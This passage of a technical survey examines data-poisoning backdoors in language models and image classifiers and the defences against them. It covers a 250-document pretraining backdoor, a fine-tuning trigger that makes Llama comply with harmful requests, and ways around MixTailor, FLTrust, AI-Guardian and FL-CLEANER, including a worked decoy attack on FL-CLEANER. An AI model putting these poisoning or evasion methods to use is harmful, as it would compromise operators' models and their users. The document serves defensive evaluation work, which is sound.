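The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears. Each poisoned document begins with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 means the text has visibly broken down.

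A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

The success of two other backdoors also depended on the number of poisoned samples. One switched the output of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted the other during fine-tuning, and it made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to its success.

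The attacker in these experiments can create the gibberish documents without knowing the model's parameters or the rest of the training data. The attacker only has to get the documents into the dataset and remember the trigger.

However, Souly and colleagues did not test their attack against any defence, such as filters that screen the data before training or methods that search a finished model for backdoors, so the figure of 250 documents applies to an operator who does nothing about poisoning. Nor did they establish whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A filter that looks for improbable text would probably catch hundreds of random tokens in a row, but an attacker who knew about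 the filter could choose a much less conspicuous behaviour, such as switching from English to German halfway through a document.

The paper acknowledges that publishing its results could encourage attackers, but points out that the attacks were already in the literature, that it does not show one surviving realistic later training, and that its code and data were withheld. It also argues that publicity helps defenders more, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, while the defender can inspect the dataset and the model afterwards. Defenders have that advantage only if they do inspect them, so the paper aims to make them aware that such attacks are possible.

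### Partition and vote

The main kind of certified defence also needs a count of poisoned samples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data into $k$ separate parts, training one model on each part and letting the models vote on every input. Each training sample affects only one model, so an attacker who inserts or removes a sample can change at most one vote.

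Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 31 for "truck", 12 for "car" and the other 7 for various other labels. An attacker gains most by turning a "truck" vote into a "car" vote, which narrows the gap of 19 by two. After nine inserted or removed samples, the vote is at worst 22 to 21 and the answer is still "truck". A tenth could make it 21 to 22. In general, if $n_c$ models vote for the winning label $c$, the answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted and removed samples is at most

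$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if label $c'$ comes before $c$ in a fixed order and 0 otherwise. The formula includes it because the method breaks ties in favour of the earlier label. Altering a sample counts as two changes because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, which may go to a different model. The vote of 31 to 12 therefore withstands only four altered samples.

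The proof requires that adding or removing one sample does not change which part any other sample goes to. The method therefore assigns each sample to a part with a hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the sample's own content. Dealing samples out in order would not work, because inserting one at the front could move all the others. Training on the same data must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort each part before training and fix the random seeds.

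The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every dataset within $\bar\rho$ changes. The attacker may know the data, the seeds and the hash function, and may send each poisoned sample to whichever model it would hurt most. The hash function therefore doesn't need to be secret. For images, Levine and Feizi compute the hash by adding up the pixel values, even though an attacker could control that sum by adjusting a few pixels.

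The operator can compute the guarantee even if the data already contain poison. If an attacker has made no more than nine changes, the clean dataset is within nine changes of the operator's, so models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes in its background section that the guarantee also covers backdoors. The vote on a picture with a trigger gives the same answer as it would have after clean training, and the trigger should have had no special effect on models trained that way.

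Differential privacy can also give guarantees that do not depend on secrecy. It limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Deng and colleagues note that its protection against poisoning holds even if the attacker has seen the whole training set.

### What the guarantee costs

The operator still has to assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the method can often certify only low limits. In Levine and Feizi's 2020 results, the certified number is the largest number of insertions and removals at which at least half of the test pictures were correctly labelled and guaranteed to stay so.

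| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poison | Certified number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

With $k$ models, the certified number can never exceed $k/2$, which is a reason to use many models. But each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, and the vote becomes less decisive. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee. Qi and colleagues' undefended network, which had a different design, was 92% accurate on the same dataset. Their attacks used 300 or 450 poisoned pictures, far more than the nine changes that the certificate covers. The proof therefore can't rule out that these attacks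 would succeed against the vote, though they might still fail.

Most of the extra computation comes after training. Each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models took only about a minute and a half to train on one graphics card, but the operator has to store all 50 and run each one for every prediction.

An operator who can rule out some kinds of poisoning gets much better figures. If the attacker can only change labels, every model can learn from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way were 89.0% accurate, with a certified number of 392 changed labels. This assumption holds only if the pictures come from a source the attacker cannot reach.

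*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees than the basic method by splitting the data into parts that overlap in a controlled way. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the learning method that needs the least data. There may therefore be little more to gain from splitting the data differently.

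Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one poisoned sample is always enough to flip a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to calculate more precisely how much label poisoning the group's existing vote can withstand.

Results on graphs show that the guarantee can disappear quickly when data are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, when an attacker can falsify labels, links or both. On one such dataset, Cora-ML, splitting the links among more than about 30 models made the vote less accurate than a simple network that ignores links. The paper's improved method restores accuracy to 70–80% in most cases.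 But when the attacker can falsify both labels and links, the data support only about ten models, and hardly any predictions are guaranteed to stay the same after even one label or link is falsified.

For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) develops guarantees based on the same kind of vote and tests the vote against an actual attack. The attacker altered 10% of a preference dataset, in which each entry records which of two answers is better, to make a billion-parameter model bring up a chosen subject. With "Trump" as the subject, the attack succeeded 36% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against a vote of 20 models. With "Starbucks", the rates were 24% and 1.6%.

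The paper takes this as a sign that voting works much better against practical attackers than its guarantees imply. But the attack came from an existing benchmark, so the experiment does not show what an attacker who planned for the vote could do. When the poison is spread over the whole dataset, all 20 models receive some. An attacker who knew how the operator assigns samples could try to concentrate the poison in the 11 parts needed for a majority, where it would be almost twice as dense.

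To certify an answer against 250 documents inserted into the pretraining data, as in Souly and colleagues' result, an operator would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the study's largest training set into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the model the operator wanted to protect.

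## Defences that rely on a secret or on chance

Levine and Feizi's vote has a proof behind it and doesn't rely on a secret. Most defences against poisoning lack such a proof, and some designers try to make up for this by hiding part of the defence or leaving part of it to chance. Either can be consistent with the maxim, under which the attacker knows the method and its probabilities but not the outcome of each random choice. A server can therefore publish its aggregation rules and how often it uses each one, as long as nobody can predict which it will use next.

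### A game with two rules

The numbers in this game are only illustrative. A server can use rule A or rule B. An attack tailored to one rule lowers the model's accuracy by 50 points if the server uses that rule and by 10 points if it uses the other. The attacker can also use an agnostic attack, which is designed without regard to the rule and lowers accuracy by 35 points under either one.

| Attack | Server uses A | Server uses B | Server tosses a coin each round |
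|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 50 | 10 | 30 on average |
| Tailored to B | 10 | 50 | 30 on average |
| Agnostic | 35 | 35 | 35 |

A server that always uses the same known rule loses 50 points. If it chooses between two rules by tossing a fair coin after the updates arrive, an attack tailored to one rule meets that rule half the time, and the average loss is 30 points. The attacker does better with the agnostic attack, so the coin only reduces the loss to 35 points. A tester who tried only tailored attacks would report a loss of 30 and overstate the coin's benefit.

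The coin can be biased. If the server uses A with probability $q$, the attack tailored to A does $10 + 40q$ damage on average, and the attack tailored to B does $50 - 40q$. Neither exceeds 35 as long as $q$ is between 0.375 and 0.625. An operator who finds that A gives better models can therefore use it five rounds in eight without losing any protection.

The operator could instead toss the coin once, before training, and keep the result secret. The expected loss is still 35 until the attacker discovers the rule, and 50 from then on. If training takes 500 rounds and the attacker needs 20 to identify the rule, the average loss is 49.4. (Averaging over rounds is a simplification, since a model can recover from early damage.)

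A secret choice among eight equally likely rules gives the attacker three bits of uncertainty, and a server that draws again each round adds three more every time. Over 100 rounds that makes 300 bits, more than the 256 in a long modern encryption key. This comparison overstates the strength of the defence, because the attacker does not have to guess the whole sequence. A poisoner who guesses the wrong rule still does some damage, whereas a codebreaker whose key is slightly wrong usually reads nothing. With eight rules and the same damage figures as before, a tailored attack does $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 50 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 10 = 15$ points of damage on average. But if the agnostic attack does 35 points of damage against all eight, the six extra rules have not reduced the damage the attacker can do.

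### What the global model gives away

A client that the server selects in two consecutive rounds can subtract the first global model from the second to see the combined update. Suppose one of 20 clients is malicious and sends an ordinary update, except that it sends 1 for a parameter that honest clients leave close to zero. That parameter moves by 0.05 under the plain mean and hardly moves under the median or the trimmed mean. Under Krum, it moves by 1 if the server selects the malicious update, because the combined update is then an exact copy of what the attacker sent.

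In real systems these signals would be harder to use, because the server may add noise and a malicious client in a large population may wait a long time to be selected twice. Still, an attacker could identify a fixed choice among eight rules with three clear probes if each ruled out half the remaining candidates. If the server instead draws a rule at random each round, the same probes reveal only which rule it has just used.

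An attacker may not need to identify the rule, since PoisonedFL and Wei and colleagues' attack both did well by watching how the global model responded. Random draws make this feedback noisier but don't remove it. An attacker who tries the same update for many rounds can still learn how well it works on average, which is what matters against a random defence.

### Drawing the aggregation rule at random

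Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) built a defence of this kind, *MixTailor*. They argue, much as Shannon did, that an attacker will eventually discover a fixed rule and tailor the attack to it. After the updates arrive, the server picks one of 64 aggregation rules at random, all equally likely. The attacker knows all 64 rules and can see every honest update, but cannot predict the server's random numbers.

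The paper proves that the mixture keeps training on course if an attack breaks only a few of the rules. Suppose it breaks $q$ of the $M$ rules. Let $b$ be the furthest that a broken rule can push the model in the wrong direction, and $\beta$ the least progress that any of the other rules makes. The average progress per round is then at least

$$\frac{(M - q)\,\beta - q\,b}{M}, \qquad \text{which is positive if} \qquad \frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{b}{\beta}.$$

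If a broken rule does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the defence works only if the attacker breaks fewer than a fifth of the rules, or at most 12 of the 64.

However, the 64 rules are 16 versions each of the median, Krum, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the updates) and Bulyan, which selects updates with one rule and combines them with another. An attack that breaks every version of one of these breaks a quarter of the pool, and the condition then holds only if $b$ is less than three times $\beta$. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues themselves point out that randomising a rule's settings protects it only weakly, because an attacker can target the structure that all the versions share. By that argument, MixTailor's secret may be closer to two bits per round than to six.

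In the MixTailor experiments, 2 of 12 clients were malicious. The attacker averaged the honest gradients, reversed the result and multiplied it by a factor $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ defeats Krum and a large one defeats the median, so an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server will use can't tell which $\epsilon$ to choose, as in the game. On MNIST, MixTailor came within 2% of the accuracy that the server would have reached by averaging only the honest gradients. Its performance was always between those of the worst and best rules in the pool.

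The hardest test used an attacker who adapted in every round. Against a fixed rule, the attacker tried four values of $\epsilon$ on a private copy of the rule and used the most harmful value. Against MixTailor, the attacker did the same with a rule picked at random from the pool.

| Server's rule on MNIST | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Krum | 83–85% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| MixTailor | 91.8–92.6% |
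| Average of honest gradients only | 97.6–97.7% |

MixTailor's figure is probably too favourable. An attacker who knows the pool should choose the $\epsilon$ that does the most damage on average over all 64 rules, instead of preparing for one rule that the server will probably not use. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues limited the attacker to one rule so that the attack would need about as much computation as the attacks on Krum and the median. They argue correctly that each rule added to the pool increases the computation the attacker needs, but testing four values of $\epsilon$ against 64 rules takes only 256 trials. By the paper's own timings, the average rule takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card, so the better attack would add about 1.3 seconds to each round.

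MixTailor averages 5 milliseconds per round, which is faster than Bulyan at 6.7 but slower than Krum at 2.2 and the median at 0.15. The paper nevertheless describes the protection as adding no computing time.

### Do attackers have to consider every noise pattern?

An operator can also add random noise to the training data. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) uses this defence against poisoned pictures that look normal and carry correct labels. The poison consists of small, carefully calculated changes to the pixels, and further changes can disrupt its effect.

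The defence adds two kinds of noise to each picture. After five passes through the data, the operator calculates "friendly" noise for each picture, which is the largest change that leaves the model's output almost the same, and then keeps it fixed. The operator also adds a smaller random change and draws it again on each pass. In one version, the random change raises or lowers each pixel by a fixed amount.

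Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the method might get around the friendly noise. They argue that the attacker can't do the same with the random noise, because a picture with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible noise patterns and the attacker would have to account for all of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the number of possible patterns has 309 digits.

The count is correct, but the attacker doesn't need to go through the patterns one by one. The aim is to do well on average over the draws, and a sample is enough to estimate an average. Write $D_r$ for the defence with random draw $r$. The attacker draws $m$ patterns from the known distribution and looks for

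$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[L(a, D_r)\bigr] \;\approx\; \max_a \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L(a, D_{r_k}).$$

If $L$ is a success rate, the standard error of its estimate from $m$ draws is at most $50/\sqrt{m}$ percentage points for any one attack. That is at most 5 points with 100 draws and 1 point with 2,500, however many noise patterns exist. The operator also relies on a small sample being enough, since the model learns to classify noisy pictures after seeing only a tiny fraction of the possible noise.

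Attackers had used this idea before. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that randomly transformed its inputs and seemed strong until its designers helped develop an attack that used the same transformations. The general method is called expectation over transformation. Liu and colleagues also mention two poisoning attacks that withstand random crops and flips because the attacker included cropped and flipped pictures when making the poison.

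They tested an attack of this kind by adding randomly drawn noise to the process that generates the poison in Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with correctly labelled pictures. In a further test, they also added friendly noise from earlier runs. The table gives averages over 24 poisoned datasets.

| What the attacker prepared for | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
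| Neither kind of noise | 83.5% ± 7.6 | 21.5% ± 8.4 |
| Random noise | 80.3% ± 8.1 | 31.1% ± 9.5 |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.1% ± 8.3 | 30.5% ± 9.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the differences are within a standard deviation. That conclusion is too strong for the figures. If the ± values show the spread across the 24 datasets, a rise of more than nine points in the average is too large to be chance. If they show the uncertainty in each average, 24 datasets are too few to tell whether preparing for the noise helped the attacker. Either way, the attack worked almost a third of the time.

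The defence is still useful, since it prevented more than half of the successes even when the attacker had prepared for it, but the number of noise patterns doesn't explain that result. Even the attack with the best average result may do badly if most random draws of the noise spoil the poison, and only a test can show whether they do.

A separate experiment suggests that much of the protection did not come from chance. It used an attack called Gradient Matching, which the attacker had not adapted to the defence. A larger amount of friendly noise alone reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 10%, and the two kinds of noise together reduced it to between 0% and 5%.

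### When the attacker can keep trying

Lucas and colleagues found that randomness can weaken defences against evasion of trained models. If a random defence classifies a malicious input correctly with probability $p$, it classifies all of $N$ independent attempts correctly with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$ and 100 attempts, this is about 37%, so an attacker who resubmits the same input has about a 63% chance of fooling the model at least once. A defence with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help. They call this weakness of random defences the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

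One demonstration used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version became less robust than a version with fixed noise as the number of attack attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote.

A fixed version could be vulnerable because an attacker who knows its noise can design an input to beat it. Lucas and colleagues therefore made fixed versions of three random defences and attacked both versions using the models' gradients. For randomized smoothing, the two were equally robust once the vote used about five copies. For a defence that cleans up noisy pictures with an energy-based model, their robustness was nearly identical. Fixing the noise did weaken DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.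 The random version classified 88% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 67% for the version with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the random version.

Lucas and colleagues take the DiffPure result as evidence that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise rather than from randomness. That is fair, but an operator who fixes the noise pattern loses 21 points, which is a large drop. Fixing the noise also undermines the theoretical guarantee of randomized smoothing, which depends on independent draws and no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise in advance.

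Randomness also makes it harder for testers to tell whether a defence works. It interferes with attacks that rely on many queries, can make a model's gradients look unhelpful even when a weakness is close by, and often forces the tester to design a special attack. With a fixed defence, a tester can search a small region of possible inputs by brute force and compare the result with what a gradient attack finds there. When Lucas and colleagues did this with k-Winners-Take-All, a fixed defence, brute force found 95% of the pictures they knew to be vulnerable, while a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. They recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a fixed version.

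Whether the Nag Factor applies to poisoning depends on how often the attacker gets to try. Someone who poisons a dataset that a company will train on once gets one attempt. In federated learning, the attacker gets a new attempt every time the server selects a malicious client. If each attempt does a little damage, the average damage matters, as in the game with two rules. But sometimes one accepted update may be enough, for instance if it plants a backdoor that lasts until the operator releases the model. Suppose such an update gets past only one of eight equally likely rules. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is $1 - (7/8)^{20}$, or about 93%, while a server that always used one of the other seven rules would have been safe. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues do not claim that MixTailor stops backdoors, and they leave attackers who can do serious damage in a single round to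 future work.

### Trusted data on the server

Some servers check updates against data of their own, which an operator might hope to keep secret as a kind of key. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean "root" dataset, which can contain fewer than 100 examples. In each round the server trains on it, just as a client would, and gets an update $u_0$. It then gives every client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $u_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. Finally, it scales all the updates to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

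$$T_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{u_i^{\top} u_0}{\lVert u_i \rVert \lVert u_0 \rVert}\right), \qquad A(u_1, \dots, u_n) = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i} T_i\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i$$

FLTrust can work even when most clients are malicious, because the server has its own reference point. The median and Krum fail under those conditions. Cao and colleagues adapted the Fang attack to FLTrust and let the attacker know the aggregation rule and every client's data and updates. With 60% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate on one version of MNIST was 0.04, the same as that of the plain weighted average without an attack.

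The root dataset is easier to replace than most data, since someone can label 100 new examples in an afternoon. But keeping it secret may not achieve much, because an attacker needs only a good guess at the direction of $u_0$, not the examples themselves. FLTrust works only if $u_0$ points roughly the same way as the honest updates, since otherwise it would give honest clients low scores too. An attacker can therefore estimate the direction of $u_0$ from any data that produces a typical update, such as the data on a compromised phone or a public dataset of the same kind.

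An illustrative calculation shows how much the secret might still help the defender. Suppose $u_0$ and the honest updates each have a cosine of 0.6 with the true gradient, and their errors are unrelated. The cosine between $u_0$ and an honest update is therefore $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which is the honest clients' trust score. The attacker controls 4 of 20 clients and sends an equal mixture of the best available guess at $u_0$ and an unrelated harmful direction. Mixing multiplies the guess's cosine with $u_0$ by about 0.71.

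| What the attacker has | Cosine of the guess with $u_0$ | Malicious clients' trust score | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from one compromised client | 0.36 | 0.25 | 15% |
| Plenty of similar public data | 0.60 | 0.42 | 23% |
| The root dataset itself | 1.00 | 0.71 | 33% |

With enough public data, the malicious clients receive more trust than the honest ones, because the attacker's estimate of the true gradient is less noisy than any single client's. Knowing the root dataset helps the attacker further, because $u_0$ also reflects the peculiarities of those 100 examples, which the attacker can then copy. In this example, similar public data partly substitutes for the root dataset, and keeping the root dataset secret reduces the malicious clients' share of the weight from 33% to 23%.

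Keeping the root dataset secret may help less over time if the server uses the same examples in every round, since each new global model depends partly on which updates the server trusted. An operator with a larger reserve of clean data could draw a new root dataset each round, so anything the attacker had learned would soon be out of date. Preventing tampering matters more than secrecy, because if an attacker can add examples to the root dataset, the server will measure every client against a poisoned reference.

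### The dispute over AI-Guardian

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023), a defence against evasion, shows how a secret that seems safe on a server can leak through the server's answers. It protects an image classifier by deliberately planting a backdoor in it. The server covers part of every incoming picture with a secret trigger, which makes the model swap the labels in a secret way, for example by calling every 3 a 7. The server then swaps them back. The backdoor should override the effect of a malicious picture that an attacker designed for the model without the trigger.

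Zhu and colleagues reported that this reduced the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.9%. They acknowledged that the operator must keep the trigger secure, but argued that this was reasonable because only the server stores it and existing methods for reconstructing triggers had failed to recover it.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, accepted their threat model. The attacker has a copy of the underlying model and can send pictures to the protected one and read its score for each label, but does not know the secret. The secret has three parts, and Carlini recovered them one at a time:

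1. The mask, which determines the pixels that the trigger covers. Changing a covered pixel has no effect on the scores, so the attacker sends a blank picture and then one picture for each pixel. For MNIST this takes 785 queries.
2. The label swap. The model has learned to give the swapped label when a picture changes in a certain way, so it is unusually easy to push a picture towards that label. The attacker can measure this on the copy, without any queries.
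3. The pattern that fills the covered pixels. The attacker adjusts a guess until the copy gives the same scores as the protected model, reusing the answers to the earlier queries.

Carlini tested each step on 100 newly trained models and recovered the secret perfectly every time. On the model that Zhu and colleagues had released, attacks that used the secret produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time. Robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. According to Carlini, the designers of AI-Guardian acknowledged that the attack defeats their defence.

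Both sides agreed that the attacker should know the method, but they disagreed about whether the trigger and the label swap counted as a key. Zhu and colleagues had considered an attacker who broke into the server and one who used existing reconstruction methods. Carlini objected that they had not tried to extract the secret through queries, although the whole defence depended on that secret.

The secret's size offered no protection. A mask over 784 pixels can hold up to 784 bits, but each query revealed one of them. Ten labels can be rearranged in about 3.6 million ways, or nearly 22 bits, but the copy of the model revealed the correct arrangement. The trigger is also awkward to replace, because the operator has to retrain the model to recognise a new one. Zhu and colleagues never defined the set of possible triggers and suggested only that users try different patterns. Without such a set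 and its probabilities, there is no system in Shannon's sense, and a tester cannot draw new keys at random to measure the defence's average performance.

An operator could make the extraction harder by returning only the most likely label, since recovering the mask and the pattern depends on comparing scores. That might not be enough, because Carlini also developed an attack that needed no queries and worked nearly as well. Withholding information is hardly an option in federated learning, because clients need the whole global model to train. After each poisoned update, the server sends the attacker millions of parameters, whereas AI-Guardian returned only ten scores.

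## Checking an evaluation against its stated assumption

A paper can grant the attacker full knowledge of a defence and then test only attacks that don't use that knowledge. Readers can check by comparing the threat model with the attacks in the experiments. If all the attacks are older than the defence and nobody adapted them to it, the results show how the defence performs against an attacker who doesn't know it.

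### FL-CLEANER's threat model and its tests

*FL-CLEANER*, the filter that checks activation maps for bad updates, is a good example because its threat model cites "Shannon's Maxim". It assumes that the attacker fully knows the aggregation method and the defence, controls fewer than half the clients and can send any update. The attacker cannot see honest clients' data or updates, or access or alter the defence's parameters.

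Before training starts, the server trains a copy of the initial model on a small set of labelled images. The paper calls these images a trigger set, but they are unrelated to backdoor triggers. The server records the copy's activation maps over several passes and uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. In every round, the server runs the same images through each client's model, subtracts the geometric median of all clients' activation maps from that client's maps, and passes the result to the autoencoder. The reconstruction error is the client's score. An honest model should score low because its result should resemble the autoencoder's training data.

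The server then sorts the scores and accepts the client with the lowest. It keeps accepting the next client as long as that client's score is no more than $\delta$ above the previous one, and blocks everyone after the first wider gap. If $e_i$ is client $i$'s score, the permitted gap is

$$\delta = \lambda\,\bigl(\max_i e_i - \min_i e_i\bigr), \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

FedCAM, the earlier filter that FL-CLEANER extends, blocks every client with an above-average score, which removes about half of them even when nobody is attacking. This is a problem when clients' data differ, because honest clients with unusual data score higher than the rest.

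The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, divided unevenly in two different ways among 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. The server selected half of the clients in each round and had a trigger set of 250 images. Four of the attacks aimed to wreck the model by reversing the signs of its weights, adding random noise, setting every weight to 0.01 or multiplying the weights by ten. The filter blocked every client that used these attacks and no honest ones. With no attackers, it blocked fewer than 1% of honest clients.

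The other two attacks planted backdoors. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. Neurotoxin plants the backdoor in parameters that training by honest clients hardly changes.

| Dataset and attack | Backdoor success, no defence | Accuracy, no defence | Backdoor success, FL-CLEANER | Accuracy, FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DBA | 95.4% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 95.0% |
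| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 9.1% | 92.8% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DBA | 6.1% | 65.8% | 0.2% | 67.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 100% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 69.1% |

Two of these four attacks failed even without a defence, so blocking them is little evidence that the defence works. In the first row, the undefended model was only 21% accurate, probably because it gave the attacker's label to nearly every input, and any operator would notice that. Only Neurotoxin on Fashion-MNIST worked roughly as a backdoor should.

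None of the six attacks uses any knowledge of FL-CLEANER. A model whose weights all equal 0.01 is very unlikely to produce the activation maps of a trained network, so a filter that inspects activation maps ought to catch it. The results support the narrower claim that the filter can tell crude attacks from honest clients with very different data. That is useful, since many filters can't do it, but the experiments don't test the attacker in the threat model.

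This mismatch is probably common. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. They say that most defences assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule, yet about 40% of the papers used simplistic attacks such as random noise or sign flipping. Around 30% used only MNIST, which is so easy to learn that a model may withstand an attack even without the defence. About half gave every client similar data, and FL-CLEANER does better than those papers on this criterion.

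### What a defence-aware test of FL-CLEANER would try first

The attacks in this part are derived from the rule as printed in the paper and have not been tested, and the scores are invented. Suppose honest clients score between 1.0 and 1.5, and the attacker's clients score 6. An attacker who has read the rule would notice that the permitted gap depends on the highest score, which any one client can raise. The attacker could therefore sacrifice one client by raising its score, which would widen the gap enough for the attacker's other clients to pass.

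| | Range of scores | Permitted gap | Gap between honest clients and accomplices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplices at 6, no decoy | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Server blocks the accomplices |
| Accomplices at 6, decoy at 21 | 20 | 6 | 4.5 | Accomplices pass, server blocks only the decoy |

A decoy at 16 would be enough, because $0.3 \times (16 - 1) = 4.5$. With 30 malicious clients out of 100 and half selected, a typical round has 15 of them, so one could act as the decoy and the other 14 could get through while the server appears to have caught an attacker. The rule keeps no record from one round to the next, so the same client can be the decoy again. According to the paper, a single destructive update that gets through can ruin the model.

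FedCAM's cruder rule would have been harder to manipulate this way. In a round with 35 honest clients whose scores average 1.25 and 14 accomplices who score 6, the decoy would have to score about 172 to raise the overall average to 6. The change that spares honest clients with unusual data also makes the threshold easier for an attacker to raise.

The attacker may not need to sacrifice a client. If two of the malicious clients score 3.0 and 4.5 and the rest score 6, each step is exactly the permitted 1.5 and the server accepts everyone. Four malicious clients with evenly spaced scores can bridge a gap of any size, because each step is at most a quarter of the range and the rule allows 30%.

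The server squashes the activation values to between 0 and 1 before the autoencoder processes them, which probably limits how high a decoy can score. The crude attacks may already score near this limit, in which case the accomplices would need milder updates, scoring no more than about 30% of the way from the honest clients' scores to the limit. A tester would then have to check whether such updates still do harm. The autoencoder's training data come from the initial global model, which the server sends out in the first round, so an attacker with a few hundred similar images could train a close copy of the autoencoder and estimate the scores in advance.

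Decoys already appear in the literature. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes colluding attackers who upload decoy models to mislead the server, and the 3DFed attack generates such models to get past a different kind of filter.

A second test would train the malicious model to have a low reconstruction error as well as a backdoor. If the error were low enough, the server could block the honest clients instead. Suppose one malicious client scores 0.7, the honest clients score 1.0 to 1.5 as before, and no client scores higher. The permitted gap is then 0.24, but the nearest honest client is 0.3 away, so the server blocks every honest client and keeps only the attacker's model.

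A designer who had tried these attacks might have measured the gap against the spread of the lower half of the scores, which a minority of clients cannot stretch upwards. The repaired rule would need its own test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that if a designer changes a defence after an evaluation, evaluators should assume the attacker knows the new version.

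### RECESS and an attacker who knows about the test

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, tested an attacker who knows their defence. In a detection round, their server sends each client a false "aggregate" made from that client's own last update, shortened and turned by up to 18 degrees. An honest client keeps moving towards what suits its data, so its reply is fairly predictable. A client that calculates its updates to do damage tends to change direction sharply. Inconsistent replies lower a client's trust score, which determines how much weight its updates get.

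The main experiments used five published attacks with 20% of clients malicious. In a further experiment on FEMNIST, the attacker knew about RECESS. The malicious clients compared each gradient they received with their own estimate of the true aggregate, and behaved honestly if they suspected a test. The table gives the accuracy of the global model, which was about 82% without an attack.

| Detection rounds | Ordinary attack, honest updates visible | Defence-aware attack, honest updates visible | Ordinary attack, honest updates hidden | Defence-aware attack, honest updates hidden |
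|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8% | 24.8% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 34.6% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 81.1% | 78.2% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| 200 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

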